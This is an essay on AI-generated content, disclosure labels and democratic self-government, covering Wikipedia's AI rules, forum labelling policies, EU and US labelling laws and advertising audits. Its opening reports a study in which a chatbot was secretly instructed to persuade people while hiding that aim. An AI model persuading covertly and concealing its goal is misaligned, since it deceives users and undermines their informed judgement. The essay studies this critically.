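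Telling people what an AI is trying to do has a larger effect than telling them it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that secretly aimed to persuade them to support a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a label saying the chatbot was AI. It rose by only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. Nearly everyone without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label added little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that even warnings about a chatbot's tendency to flatter did not make people less susceptible to its advice.

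These results seriously weaken the case for labels as protection against persuasion. If self-government depended on citizens resisting AI arguments, an "AI-generated" label would do little to help. Gallegos and colleagues conclude that reducing persuasion should not be the main reason for requiring labels.

Despite these results, labels may still be useful to a self-governing public. Machine authorship is no reason for citizens to reject a sound argument, and a label that made them do so would hardly improve their judgement. But they may need to know the author for other decisions, such as whether to join a discussion at all. The German experiment suggests that knowing would change what some people do.

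Citizens also need to know how many of their neighbours hold a view. Suppose the town council receives four hundred letters in favour of opening the square to cars, and one campaigner generated three hundred of them. A councillor who learns this may find the argument as convincing as before, but she should no longer believe that four hundred residents wrote to her. Gallegos and colleagues warn that a small group could use AI to fake public support like this. Their experiment measured how much a message changed readers' own views. It did not measure how many other people readers thought shared the message's opinion, and a label could change that estimate without affecting readers' own views.

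## Wikipedia's decisions on machine-written text

Volunteers write English Wikipedia and make most of its rules in discussions that anyone can read or join. In 2025 and 2026 they used these discussions to decide how much AI could be used to write the encyclopedia. This gave them the kind of say that the council in the earlier example denied its residents over the market square.

### A trial that the editors stopped

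The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, develops the site's software but does not write its articles. On 2 June 2025, its web team told editors about a coming two-week trial of AI-generated summaries at the top of articles on the mobile site. The plan was not deceptive, because readers would have to opt in and the summaries were labelled "machine-generated".

Editors objected anyway. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers and to our reputation", and who thought it excellent that Wikipedia had become known for "sober boringness". *Happy 7 millionth!* (Soni, Robertsky and colleagues, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, *The Signpost*, says others found inaccuracies in the sample summary. The team put the trial on hold after 11 days of discussion.

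Editors later discovered that the Foundation had already run a small test in December 2024 with readers who had installed a browser extension for such experiments. The extension offered summaries more than 10,000 times and readers opened them 825 times. Of the 101 who said whether a summary was useful, about 75 said yes.

This is weak evidence that readers would like the feature. Only about one offer in twelve led to a click, and only about one click in eight led to an answer. People who install an extension to try new features are also unlikely to be typical readers. Readers can tell at once whether a summary is easy to follow, but they have to read the article to tell whether it is accurate. Editors who checked the summaries found errors and promotional phrasing.

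### From new articles to all article text

Wikipedia's editors make most major rules through a "request for comment". They argue on a public page, and an uninvolved editor then judges which side has the better support, weighing the strength of the arguments as well as the number of editors on each side. Anyone can later propose a change.

In 2023, Wikipedia editors thought a ban on AI was too harsh. In August 2025, they agreed to let administrators quickly delete pages that plainly came from a language model without human review. After a further discussion in October, they adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover additions to existing articles.

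German-language Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when almost two-thirds of participants backed a general ban on AI-generated articles, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. English Wikipedia followed on 20 March, with a count of 40 to 2 according to Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles*. The new guideline prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some after checking them, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, if they know that language well enough.

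The reason given in the guideline is that such text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Those policies require, for example, that readers can check each claim against a published source. Workload mattered too. Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, warns in Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles.

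Some editors gave a reason other than quality. The influential editor Barkeep49 told Adair that "It's important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans." Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, objected to the quality of the models' output. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reported him saying in June 2026 that models invent things less often than before but that the problem was still "very, very bad". Barkeep49's preference is about provenance, so it would remain even if models became reliable enough to resolve Wales's objection. By October, Lebleu was discussing a "purely human-written corpus" in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

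The rules are hard to enforce, since some people naturally write like a language model. Under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may undo contributions without reviewing each one if the contributor has a history of AI use. This will sometimes remove sound work. Any editor can restore the text, but must first check it against its sources.

Editors also barred AI from the talk pages where they discuss articles, according to the nonprofit Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The rule makes it harder for one person to fake a crowd of supporters there, as the campaigner did with the council's letters.

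### Labels on two discussion forums

Two smaller communities chose to label AI text rather than ban it. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, requires authors to put AI text in a marked block that names the model. The rule also covers AI text that a person has edited and human text that a model has substantially revised. Text needs no label if a model only helped with light edits or research.

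The moderators' argument is about testimony. Readers of a post want to engage with the thinking of the person who wrote it. If someone asks an author why she is so sure of a claim, and she finds that a model added it and she isn't sure of it, the post has misinformed readers about what she believes, even if the claim is true.

One regular author, who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them, objected that readers would take the block to mean "LLM slop which you should ignore". The moderators answered that light tidying of dictation did not need a block. They rejected the author's suggestion of a tag showing how much AI had contributed, because readers of a post labelled "50% AI" would not know which statements were testimony.

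The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, uses almost exactly that kind of tag. Its moderators call a ban "authoritarian" and the absence of rules "laissez-faire", and say they want to let readers decide whether to read AI text. They first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some who had barely used it added needless notices, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026 the site has run each post through Pangram, the detection program, and labelled it as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written if the score is high enough. Authors can dispute a label.

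One member had objected that the earlier disclosure rule would let someone repeat a model's bad reasoning in her own words without disclosing anything, while requiring a notice on careful work drafted with AI. That is true, but it counts against the rule only if the notice is meant to indicate quality. Another member answered that human interaction mattered as well as good reasoning, and claimed "the right to know who I'm interacting with".

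Labels suit forum posts because a post usually has one author, whom readers can question. A Wikipedia article may contain sentences by hundreds of people who keep revising one another's work, so a label on an AI paragraph would soon be out of date. This helps explain why Wikipedia chose a ban, though the ban leaves Wikipedia's readers with less choice than readers of either forum have.

### What people want as consumers and as citizens

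A reader in a hurry might tap an AI summary and still vote to keep such summaries off Wikipedia. Several theorists hold that both choices can reflect what she really wants, while defenders of revealed preference would say that only the tap does and that the vote is insincere.

In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), the political theorist Jon Elster criticised theories that treat politics as a way of adding up private wants. A consumer's options differ mainly in how they affect her, but a citizen's choices also affect other people, so a citizen should have to defend her choices to them with reasons that go beyond her own convenience.

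The philosopher Mark Sagoff illustrated the difference in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) by asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Far more of them expected to visit the resort than the untouched valley, but nearly all opposed building it. An economist who judged their political views by their likely visits would have wrongly concluded that they supported the resort.

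Cass Sunstein made a similar point in *Preferences and Politics* (1991), where he noted that people may watch situation comedies yet support rules that put more serious programmes on television. They might want a law to hold them to their better intentions, or be willing to give something up only if others do too. The same reasons could lead someone who lets AI songs play in her kitchen to vote for public money to keep local musicians working.

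However, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) that because one vote hardly ever decides an election, voters can use it to express an attitude while giving up almost nothing. Abel and Johnson's readers did something similar when they rated AI stories lower but offered as much money for the endings. A poll in which a majority favors human-made music may therefore overstate what people would sacrifice for it. This criticism applies less to Wikipedia's editors, because they do the extra writing if they reject AI text and remove the bad text if they allow it.

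Open debate can also distort what people say. Elster warned that agreement after discussion may come from conformity, and Kuran would expect preference falsification on a signed public page. The 40 to 2 vote may overstate agreement among editors, since doubters can stay away. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, cite the proposer's view that editors had long been divided, until "holdouts of cautious optimism" turned to worry. The proposer may be right that people changed their minds, but a secret ballot would be better evidence.

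### Deciding together

Even if everyone chose as a conscientious citizen, their separate choices would not make a joint decision. Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew a related distinction in *The Social Contract* (1762) between the general will, which aims at the common interest, and the "will of all", which is only a sum of private wills. Recent philosophers have tried to explain what a joint decision adds to separate choices without assuming that a people has a mind of its own.

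Anna Stilz considers a colonial power that governs a territory justly and efficiently and protects everyone's rights. Many people would still think that it wronged the inhabitants. In *The Value of Self-Determination* (2016), Stilz explains this by people's interest in being co-authors of the institutions that govern them, so that they can see those institutions as reflecting judgements they share and not as something others have imposed, however kindly. On this view, the editors would have had a complaint even if the Foundation had forced excellent summaries on them, because good results do not make up for the lack of a say.

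A sceptic can reply that democracy gives no one much authorship, since one editor among forty-two did not control the outcome and a voter in a national election controls even less. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* (2022), Adam Lovett and Jake Zuehl agree that the outcome is not up to any one person, but argue that people can be joint authors of something none of them controls, as when several people write a play. They think joint authorship depends on the result coming from a shared intention, and that it is valuable in itself.

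Their account helps explain why concealment matters. A million people who each play an unlabelled song may together make AI music profitable without intending or deciding to, because they do not know that they are doing it. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, knew what they were deciding, could argue for another wording, and can reopen the matter.

If AI songs were labelled and everyone still played them, each listener would have chosen her own music, but listeners would not have decided together what should happen to musicians. Most social changes happen this way. Nobody voted for supermarkets to replace grocers, and a society that voted on every such change would have little time for anything else. The demand for a joint decision is strongest where people can have something only if others cooperate, such as a square without cars or a forum where everyone is human, and much weaker for something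 like a bedtime playlist.

### Manufactured and engineered consent

People have worried for about a century that leaders produce the consent they then appeal to. In *Liberty and the News* (1920), the American journalist Walter Lippmann asked whether government by consent could survive when "the manufacture of consent is an unregulated private enterprise". He argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to a picture of the world that others have largely supplied, so whoever controls the picture can influence what people agree to. He doubted that ordinary citizens could master most public questions, and he preferred having independent experts inform those who govern to letting the public decide more.

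Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, viewed it more favorably. His essay *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) describes how to win support for ideas by studying the public and planning a campaign, and defends this as part of the democratic freedom to persuade. In 1929, while working for the American Tobacco Company, he arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a gesture of women's freedom. Newspaper readers saw what looked like a spontaneous protest and had no way of knowing that a cigarette company was behind it.

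Bernays was right that persuasion belongs in a democracy. A company that advertises AI songs as good, cheap and made by AI is using that freedom to persuade. But at the parade, Bernays hid who was speaking and made a client's wish look like the public's. Concealed AI content can have a similar effect without a campaign if a company reports how many people chose it but not what they thought they were choosing.

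### How private deception could harm the public

Deceiving Tess about a song wrongs her. To show that the public has also lost something, a critic has to explain how the harm spreads beyond the people deceived, which it might do in at least three ways.

Deceiving people about AI-made content can produce false evidence about what the public wants. Suppose a culture ministry is deciding whether to fund local musicians, and a streaming company reports that listeners finish AI songs as often as human ones. If the listeners thought that people had made all the songs, officials who conclude that the public would be content without musicians will misjudge it. Even critics of AI make similar inferences. In a June 2025 comment under *The Signpost*'s report on the summaries, one editor complained that others were generating articles with language models, and added that "this is what people apparently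 want". Nine months later, nearly everyone in the discussion voted to forbid generating articles this way.

This harm occurs only if someone claims the figures prove more than they do and others believe the claim. It is also the easiest of the three to repair, because running a decent survey or seeing what people choose when the options are labelled can correct the mistake.

Human-made alternatives can disappear before anyone has decided whether to keep them. For example, a publisher of walking guides might have 5,000 buyers and need 3,000 to cover the cost of sending people out to walk the routes. If a rival brought out cheaper AI guides, 2,000 of those buyers might happily switch knowing what they were, and another 1,500 might switch only if they thought a person had walked the route.

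| How the rival sells its guides | Buyers who switch | Buyers who stay | The human guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI-made | 2,000 | 3,000 | Survive |
| Unlabelled | 3,500 | 1,500 | Close |

Without the label, the publisher stops producing the human-made guides, although 3,000 of the 5,000 buyers wanted to keep buying them. The 1,500 who were never fooled lose them as well. If the publisher's walkers then find other work, bringing the guides back later will cost much more than keeping them would have. People may also stop missing what they can no longer get, which Elster called "sour grapes", after the fox in the fable. A survey taken afterwards would then be unreliable evidence of what they would have chosen before.

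The figures are invented to show that the harm is possible. On Deezer, where AI tracks make up at most 3% of streams, the harm has hardly begun. Wikipedia better shows how hard a change can be to undo. Once machine-written sentences have spread through an encyclopedia, editors have to find them among the human ones, and they have already resorted to removing some people's work without reviewing it.

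People do not debate a change they have not noticed. If they notice it only after it has become normal, its defenders can say that everyone has already accepted it. When the Foundation announced its summaries, editors stopped them within two weeks. The December test had drawn no debate because few editors knew about it. Members of r/changemyview could not object to the breach of their rule until the experiment was over.

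### Whether market choices were ever votes

A defender of concealment can reply that nobody who plays a song thinks she is voting. On this view, hiding that the song was made by AI cannot have rigged a vote, and it is an exaggeration to say that it deprives people of self-government.

Plays are indeed not votes, but then nobody, including the defender, can cite them as the public's verdict in favour of AI. Some economists have compared buying to voting. Ludwig von Mises, for example, described capitalism as a consumers' democracy with a daily ballot in the marketplace. On that view, an unlabelled AI song is like a ballot paper with the wrong name beside the box, so the count is weak evidence that the public supports AI.

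The reply answers the worry about false evidence where companies keep their figures private or describe them accurately. It does not answer the other two worries, because the walking guides close whether or not their buyers were voting, and people cannot debate a change that nobody knows about.

### Many small deceivers

Another reply is that nobody is deceiving the public as a whole, because thousands of publishers, musicians and marketers each hide a little AI use for their own reasons, and none of them has the power or the aim to settle a public question.

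This is a good reason not to accuse any of them of usurping democracy. The harm can still be real, just as a river can become foul when many households each pour in a little. Hidden authorship can close the walking guides whether one seller or many practise it, and an industry's total figures are equally misleading whoever contributed to them. A common rule would be a better response to such harms than blame.

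The claim about debate is weaker. When many people conceal things separately, some get caught. Within weeks, Reddit users suspected that The Velvet Sundown was AI-made. Deezer publishes figures on AI uploads, and AI authorship is now one of the most debated subjects in publishing and music, so the public can clearly still argue about the question. The worry still applies mainly to places that one institution controls, such as a forum, an app, or a dominant platform that does not let outsiders see how much of its content is AI-made.

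### Readers who were never asked

Wikipedia has many millions of readers, and its editors are a tiny fraction of them. Forty-two editors took part in the vote that *Quartz* reports. Some readers struggle with long, technical articles, and a labelled summary they could ignore might have helped them. The editors stopped the trial before anyone could find out. Anyone who objects to making decisions for people without asking them ought to be uncomfortable with this.

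Robert Goodin, whose test for manipulation was discussed earlier, argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that in principle everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. By that standard, readers should have had a say in the decision about the summaries. Wikipedia partly meets this standard because any reader can join a discussion, but a teenager who wants help with her chemistry homework will not know the discussion exists.

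Wikipedia's editors have a stronger claim than readers to decide what appears under its name, because they write the articles and answer for mistakes. Their decision also left readers free to get AI summaries elsewhere, since Wikipedia's licence lets others copy its articles and add summaries, and a reader can paste an article into a chatbot.

Still, critics of AI who cite the 40 to 2 result as proof that the public rejects AI text make the same mistake as a company that cites unlabelled streams as proof that the public accepts it. The worry about false evidence remains, but it applies to both sides. The worry about lost alternatives also remains, because readers who might want a human encyclopedia would lose it along with the editors. The editors kept the question open to debate among themselves, but opened it to readers only in a formal sense.

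### Majorities and taste

Liberals will find one objection most serious, that a majority should not decide what other people may enjoy. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what someone gets herself, from external preferences, about what others get. A wish that nobody should read AI novels is an external preference. Dworkin argued that counting such preferences can deny people equal respect, because it lets some citizens' views about how others should live count against those others.

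This is a strong objection to a general ban. If Nora's friend enjoys AI stories, most people's contempt for them is no reason to take them away. The objection does not apply in the same way to an association's rules for its own work. A choir that sings only unaccompanied music, for example, does not dictate anyone's taste.

It also does not justify concealment. Both worries remain, because asking for accurate evidence about what people want, or for a debate that might end with the public welcoming AI, does not impose a taste on anyone.

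The complaint about lost alternatives is only partly justified. People who love human walking guides have no right to make others keep buying them, and if 2,500 buyers had knowingly preferred the AI version, the closure of the human guides would have wronged no one. Those who miss them could still ask their fellow citizens for a subsidy, as people do for opera, though they might lose the vote. But they can fairly object that the guides closed because the rival misled 1,500 people who also wanted human guides.

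## Laws that require AI content to be labelled

If a law had required the rival publisher to label its walking guides as AI-made, the publisher could not have misled those 1,500 buyers, and anyone who wanted AI guides could still have bought them. The European Union, China, New York and California have all introduced labelling rules since 2024. None of them covers all AI content, and they often leave out the kinds for which people most want a human author.

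### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, contains four duties concerning AI content.

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
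- Providers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made.
- Deployers must disclose deep fakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
- Deployers who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

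If a deep fake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in a note beside it. AI text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

An amendment to the Act in July 2026 gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which comes with an optional EU icon. According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the part on machine-readable marks, and 219 organisations, including Lufthansa and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites, signed the part on visible labels.

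These rules would do little for the people in the earlier examples. Nora's friend gave her the stories privately, so he is not a deployer. A publisher could also sell her an unlabelled AI novel, because the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude "AI-generated fantasy novels" from the labelling duty for text.

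Ines, who received an AI-drafted message from a support service, would probably get no help from these laws either. The disclosure duty for chatbots applies only where the AI communicates with a person directly and not through a human intermediary, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A helper who glances at a draft and sends it is presumably an intermediary, so the service would have to tell Ines about the AI only if the model answered her itself.

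Tess has a better case. The guidelines treat a realistic picture of an invented person as a deep fake, so a band like The Velvet Sundown would now have to disclose that AI made its musicians' portraits. They also treat AI music in an existing artist's individual style as a deep fake that qualifies for the lighter rule, but it is less clear whether a song that doesn't imitate a particular artist needs a label. Spotify has no duty under Article 50 if it only hosts the songs, and makers need not label deep fakes they generated before August 2026. Tess could therefore still hear the band's 2025 albums without a label.

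Most of these gaps follow from what lawmakers were trying to prevent. The European Commission lists impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale, and a fantasy novel is unlikely to be used for any of them. Article 50 mainly protects people from being misled about the world, and only sometimes about an author.

### New York, California and China

New York's labelling law covers only advertisements. Anyone who makes one for goods or services must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines this as a digital creation meant to give the impression of a human performer who is not recognisable as any real one. An AI-generated woman who praises a face cream is an example. The requirement took effect on 9 June 2026, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer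 disclosure law*.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that detects their own systems' output. The Act does not require marks in text. A 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms and camera makers that take effect later.

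In March 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued measures on labelling AI content, which took effect that September (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). The measures require both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms must also check uploads for hidden labels and mark content as suspected AI if they find other signs that AI made it.

| Rules | Main duties | Main exceptions | Penalties |
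|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers mark AI output for software to detect. Deployers disclose deep fakes and AI text on public matters. | Text under human review and editorial responsibility. Lighter disclosure for evident art. | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) |
| New York | Advertisers disclose synthetic performers they know about. | In the bill as introduced: audio advertisements, translation of a human performer, and some promotion for films, games and similar works. | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones |
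| California | Large providers add hidden marks, offer a visible label and supply a detection tool. | Text, and systems with a million monthly users or fewer. | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| China | Providers add visible and hidden labels. Platforms check for them. | A provider may leave off the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling. | Those in other Chinese laws |

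### McClatchy and the editorial exemption

The EU's exemption for edited text matters most to newspapers. McClatchy's plan to publish AI-assembled articles under its reporters' names is a useful test of the exemption, although the company is American and the dispute over the plan did not arise under EU law.

Suppose a European newspaper did the same. An AI tool turns a reporter's article and notes on a town council's budget into a separate piece for parents about school spending, and the paper publishes it under her name. Because the subject is local politics, the paper must disclose the use of AI unless it qualifies for the exemption.

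The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which a newspaper must label an AI summary of its own article about a council decision. The summary is exempt if an editor with authority to change or reject it has checked the facts and the publisher takes responsibility for it. Correcting the spelling or approving the summary after a quick look is not enough. The paper would also lose the exemption if the AI tool made substantive changes after the editor had approved the article.

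So McClatchy could have left such articles unlabelled if its editors had checked them properly. The exemption depends on whether someone has checked the text and takes responsibility for it, so the reporter's name at the top would have made no difference. A reader could rely on the facts in the article and still be wrong about who wrote it.

There is a good argument for the exemption. Newspaper editors have long rewritten reporters' copy, and most people read an article about school budgets to learn about the budgets. An accountable editor protects them against error better than a label does. Many people would also be uneasy if a regulator could inspect how a newsroom edits its stories. The argument is persuasive for an unsigned summary, but less so for an article with a byline, because a byline tells readers who did the work. McClatchy can hardly argue that the bylines meant nothing, since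 it wanted them for their authority.

The reporters had their own interest in the matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay quotes McClatchy's chief of staff, Kathy Vetter, as saying of reporters whose contracts did not let them remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name." Whether a reporter could refuse therefore depended on her contract. Those who did withhold their names argued that the articles damaged trust between local newsrooms and their communities. Their strike also gave readers a clue, since a missing byline at least suggests that something is unusual about an article. The EU's exemption would have let a publisher withhold that clue.

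### How often advertisers disclose AI

The largest check of advertisements so far comes from Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting AI content and so benefits if the problem looks serious. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes the company's October report. In September 2026, Resemble AI searched for 509 companies in Meta's public archive of Facebook and Instagram advertisements and ran 37,768 images and videos through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 (8.9%) as AI-made or AI-altered. Only two of those mentioned AI in the advertisement's text.

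Some of the 3,379 flags will be wrong, about 350 if the detector mistakes one genuine file in a hundred for AI. But two disclosures would be very few even if half of the flags were wrong. A more important limit is that Resemble counted only disclosures in the advertisement's text, not labels inside the picture or ones that Meta added beside it.

The figures also do not show how many advertisers broke the law. Resemble could not establish where most of the advertisements ran. New York's rule applies only to synthetic performers, and 46% of the AI files that Resemble classified showed a person. In the EU, an advertiser may put a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape without a label if the picture does not mislead people about the car. Advertisers there also do not have to label deep fakes they generated before August, and these may include many that ran in September.

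The audit is better evidence of what viewers learn. Resemble judged that 70% of the AI files it classified were made to pass as real photographs or footage, and the accompanying text almost never disclosed that they were not real.

New York's penalties may be too small to change this. Suppose an advertiser thinks it has a 5% chance of paying the $1,000 penalty. Its expected cost is $50, so it gains by hiding the AI performer if a label would lose it more than $50 in sales. The real risk could be much higher, because Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that the law does not define whether each advertisement, placement or day counts as a separate violation. The law also names no authority to enforce the rule.

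### Why creators hide their use of AI

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled the same decision for creators on platforms such as YouTube. In the model, each creator decides whether to use AI and, if so, whether to disclose it. Viewers value content less when it carries an AI label, and even less when the platform catches a creator hiding AI use.

In an invented example, simpler than the model, an AI-made video earns $100 without a label and $80 with one. The platform catches 30% of unlabelled AI videos, and a creator who is caught loses $40 in earnings and pays a fine. If there were no fine, leaving off the label would cost her $12 on average (30% of $40) and adding it would cost $20, so she would leave it off. Labelling would earn her more on average only if the fine were above about $27.

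Wu and colleagues find that a platform benefits from mandatory disclosure only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. As AI improves, the platform's best policy shifts from strict enforcement to partial checks and eventually to no enforcement. Disclosure also leaves creators as a group worse off and can discourage good AI work once the technology is advanced.

"Benefits" here means profit for the platform. The model does not measure whether viewers got the kind of work they wanted, and it treats their lower opinion of labelled work as a problem for the platform to manage. If the model is right about platforms, they will lose interest in labelling AI content as it improves and becomes harder for viewers to recognise. This is a reason not to leave labelling to the platforms.

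### Whether labels steer people away from good work

An AI label can lower people's opinion of accurate news, just as it lowers their ratings of stories and paintings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

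People who saw the label rated the same article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale. They were also less interested in learning about the policy, but the label did not significantly change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which suggests that some of the effect came from unfamiliarity. The label was at the end of the article. The EU requires disclosure at the start, where it might affect readers more or put some off reading at all.

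The legal scholar Orly Lobel thinks such effects can make disclosure harmful. Lobel's *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?* describes an experiment in which doctors received advice about chest X-rays. People wrote all of the advice, but the researchers attributed some of it to AI, and radiologists rated the same advice lower when it had that label. A label that leads a doctor to ignore good advice can harm the patient. Lobel rejects a general duty to distinguish human from AI content and thinks disclosure should depend on its purpose.

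Lobel's argument is strongest where people want only the right answer. A patient presumably cares more about a correct diagnosis than about who suggested it. The argument is weaker for novels, because some readers want a human author as well as a good book.

Leaving off the label also steers people, as it did when Tess played a song she would have skipped if it had been labelled. Every way of presenting a song has some influence, but a true label influences people by giving them relevant information, which is hard to call trickery.

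Lawmakers could still misuse labels. If they chose an alarming design because they thought people should avoid AI novels, they would be replacing readers' judgement with their own, much as Nora's friend did. Labels can be plain instead. The EU's optional icons include one for AI-generated content and one for AI-modified content, with no suggestion that either is dangerous.

### Free speech and consumers' curiosity

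In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The most awkward precedent for labelling laws involves a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The US Food and Drug Administration had found no significant difference in the milk, and Vermont defended its law by citing the public's wish to know rather than a health risk.

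In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), a federal appeals court sided with the dairy producers by two votes to one, holding that "consumer curiosity alone is not a strong enough state interest" to justify compelling even a true statement. Many Vermonters objected to how the milk was produced, regardless of its taste, so the case concerned the same kind of preference that Noti-Victor defends for art. Judge Pierre Leval dissented because he thought that the producers' real aim was to conceal how they made the milk, and that Vermonters had serious reasons for wanting to know, such as the health of the cows and the survival of small farms.

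Courts could still uphold AI labels despite the ruling. American courts are more lenient towards factual disclosures that prevent buyers from being misled, and Deezer's survey suggests that many listeners hold a false belief about who makes their music, whereas Vermont's milk drinkers were more likely just uninformed. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), another appeals court upheld labels stating which country meat came from, and accepted consumers' interest in this information as one possible reason for requiring them. But the *Amestoy* court's decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, so the state would be wise to defend its advertising law as protection against deception and not only as a way to satisfy consumers' curiosity.

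The press has stronger protection. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from applying its disclosure law for political advertisements to newspapers' websites. Viljoen, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI labels differ from that law because they would apply to articles on any subject rather than singling out political speech. But Viljoen accepts that political speech and entertainment outside a commercial exchange have more protection against mandatory labels.

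The EU's rule on text would be hard to defend in an American court under this reasoning. It applies only to text about matters of public interest, such as politics and public health, and does not cover fantasy novels. A court would probably find that the rule depends on a text's subject and burdens the most protected kind of speech. A New York advertiser selling face cream would have a much weaker claim against a labelling law, because advertising receives less protection.

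### Work that people and machines make together

A simple label works badly for content made partly by people and partly by AI. Lobel asks whether people should be told when a human passes on a machine's output unchanged, or when 90% or 50% of it comes from the machine. Meta had this problem in 2024, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had retouched with AI tools. Rijo reports that Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained. The new wording no longer implies that the photographer faked the picture, but it gives viewers less information.

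The EU tries to avoid the problem by exempting minor changes. Adjusting the colours of a photograph or removing a passer-by from the background does not usually make it a deep fake, although the same edit to a news photograph might matter. The separate icon for modified work also helps, but it does not show whether AI changed the sky or a politician's face.

*Regulating Authenticity in Artificial Times* argues that Article 50 confuses what is artificial with what is inauthentic or untrustworthy. The paper proposes telling people why someone used AI, what data the system drew on, and what professional values the publisher follows. A dissident who uses an AI voice to stay anonymous may be entirely sincere, and detailed disclosure could expose her.

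The proposal would suit a long investigation better than a ten-second video, where few people would read so much. Nora also wants to know whether a person wrote a text, and she cannot learn that from a publisher's professional values, though they may help her decide whether to trust it. A short label could state whether a person wrote the text, with a link to the details for anyone who wants them.

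### Whether a label gives people back their choice

A label lets people turn down an AI-made book or song, but it does not provide a human-made alternative. If the walking guides by human authors were no longer published, buyers would learn from the label that a guide was AI-made but would have no other kind to choose. Labels therefore protect choice best when they are introduced while people can still choose human-made work.

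Partial labelling can also mislead. A reader who has heard that Europe requires AI labels may take an unlabelled article or novel for human work. She could easily be wrong, because Article 50 exempts some AI-made text. An exempt publisher could avoid misleading her by adding a label anyway, or by not putting a reporter's name on an article that a machine assembled.

The hidden marks may eventually give people more choice than the visible labels. They apply to novels and songs as well as deep fakes, so a bookshop or streaming service could use them to let customers filter out AI work, much as Deezer plans to do with its own detector. The marks are not fully reliable, especially in short texts, and Article 50 does not require shops or streaming services to read them or offer a filter.

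Viljoen considers labels a stopgap because they affect only what buyers demand. Viljoen would also give journalists, artists and other workers collective rights over the use of their work to build AI systems, so that they could bargain over whether their work is used and share in the proceeds. McClatchy's reporters could then negotiate about the tool itself as well as their names. Such rights could keep human work available for readers to choose, but they could also let established workers block tools that readers would welcome.

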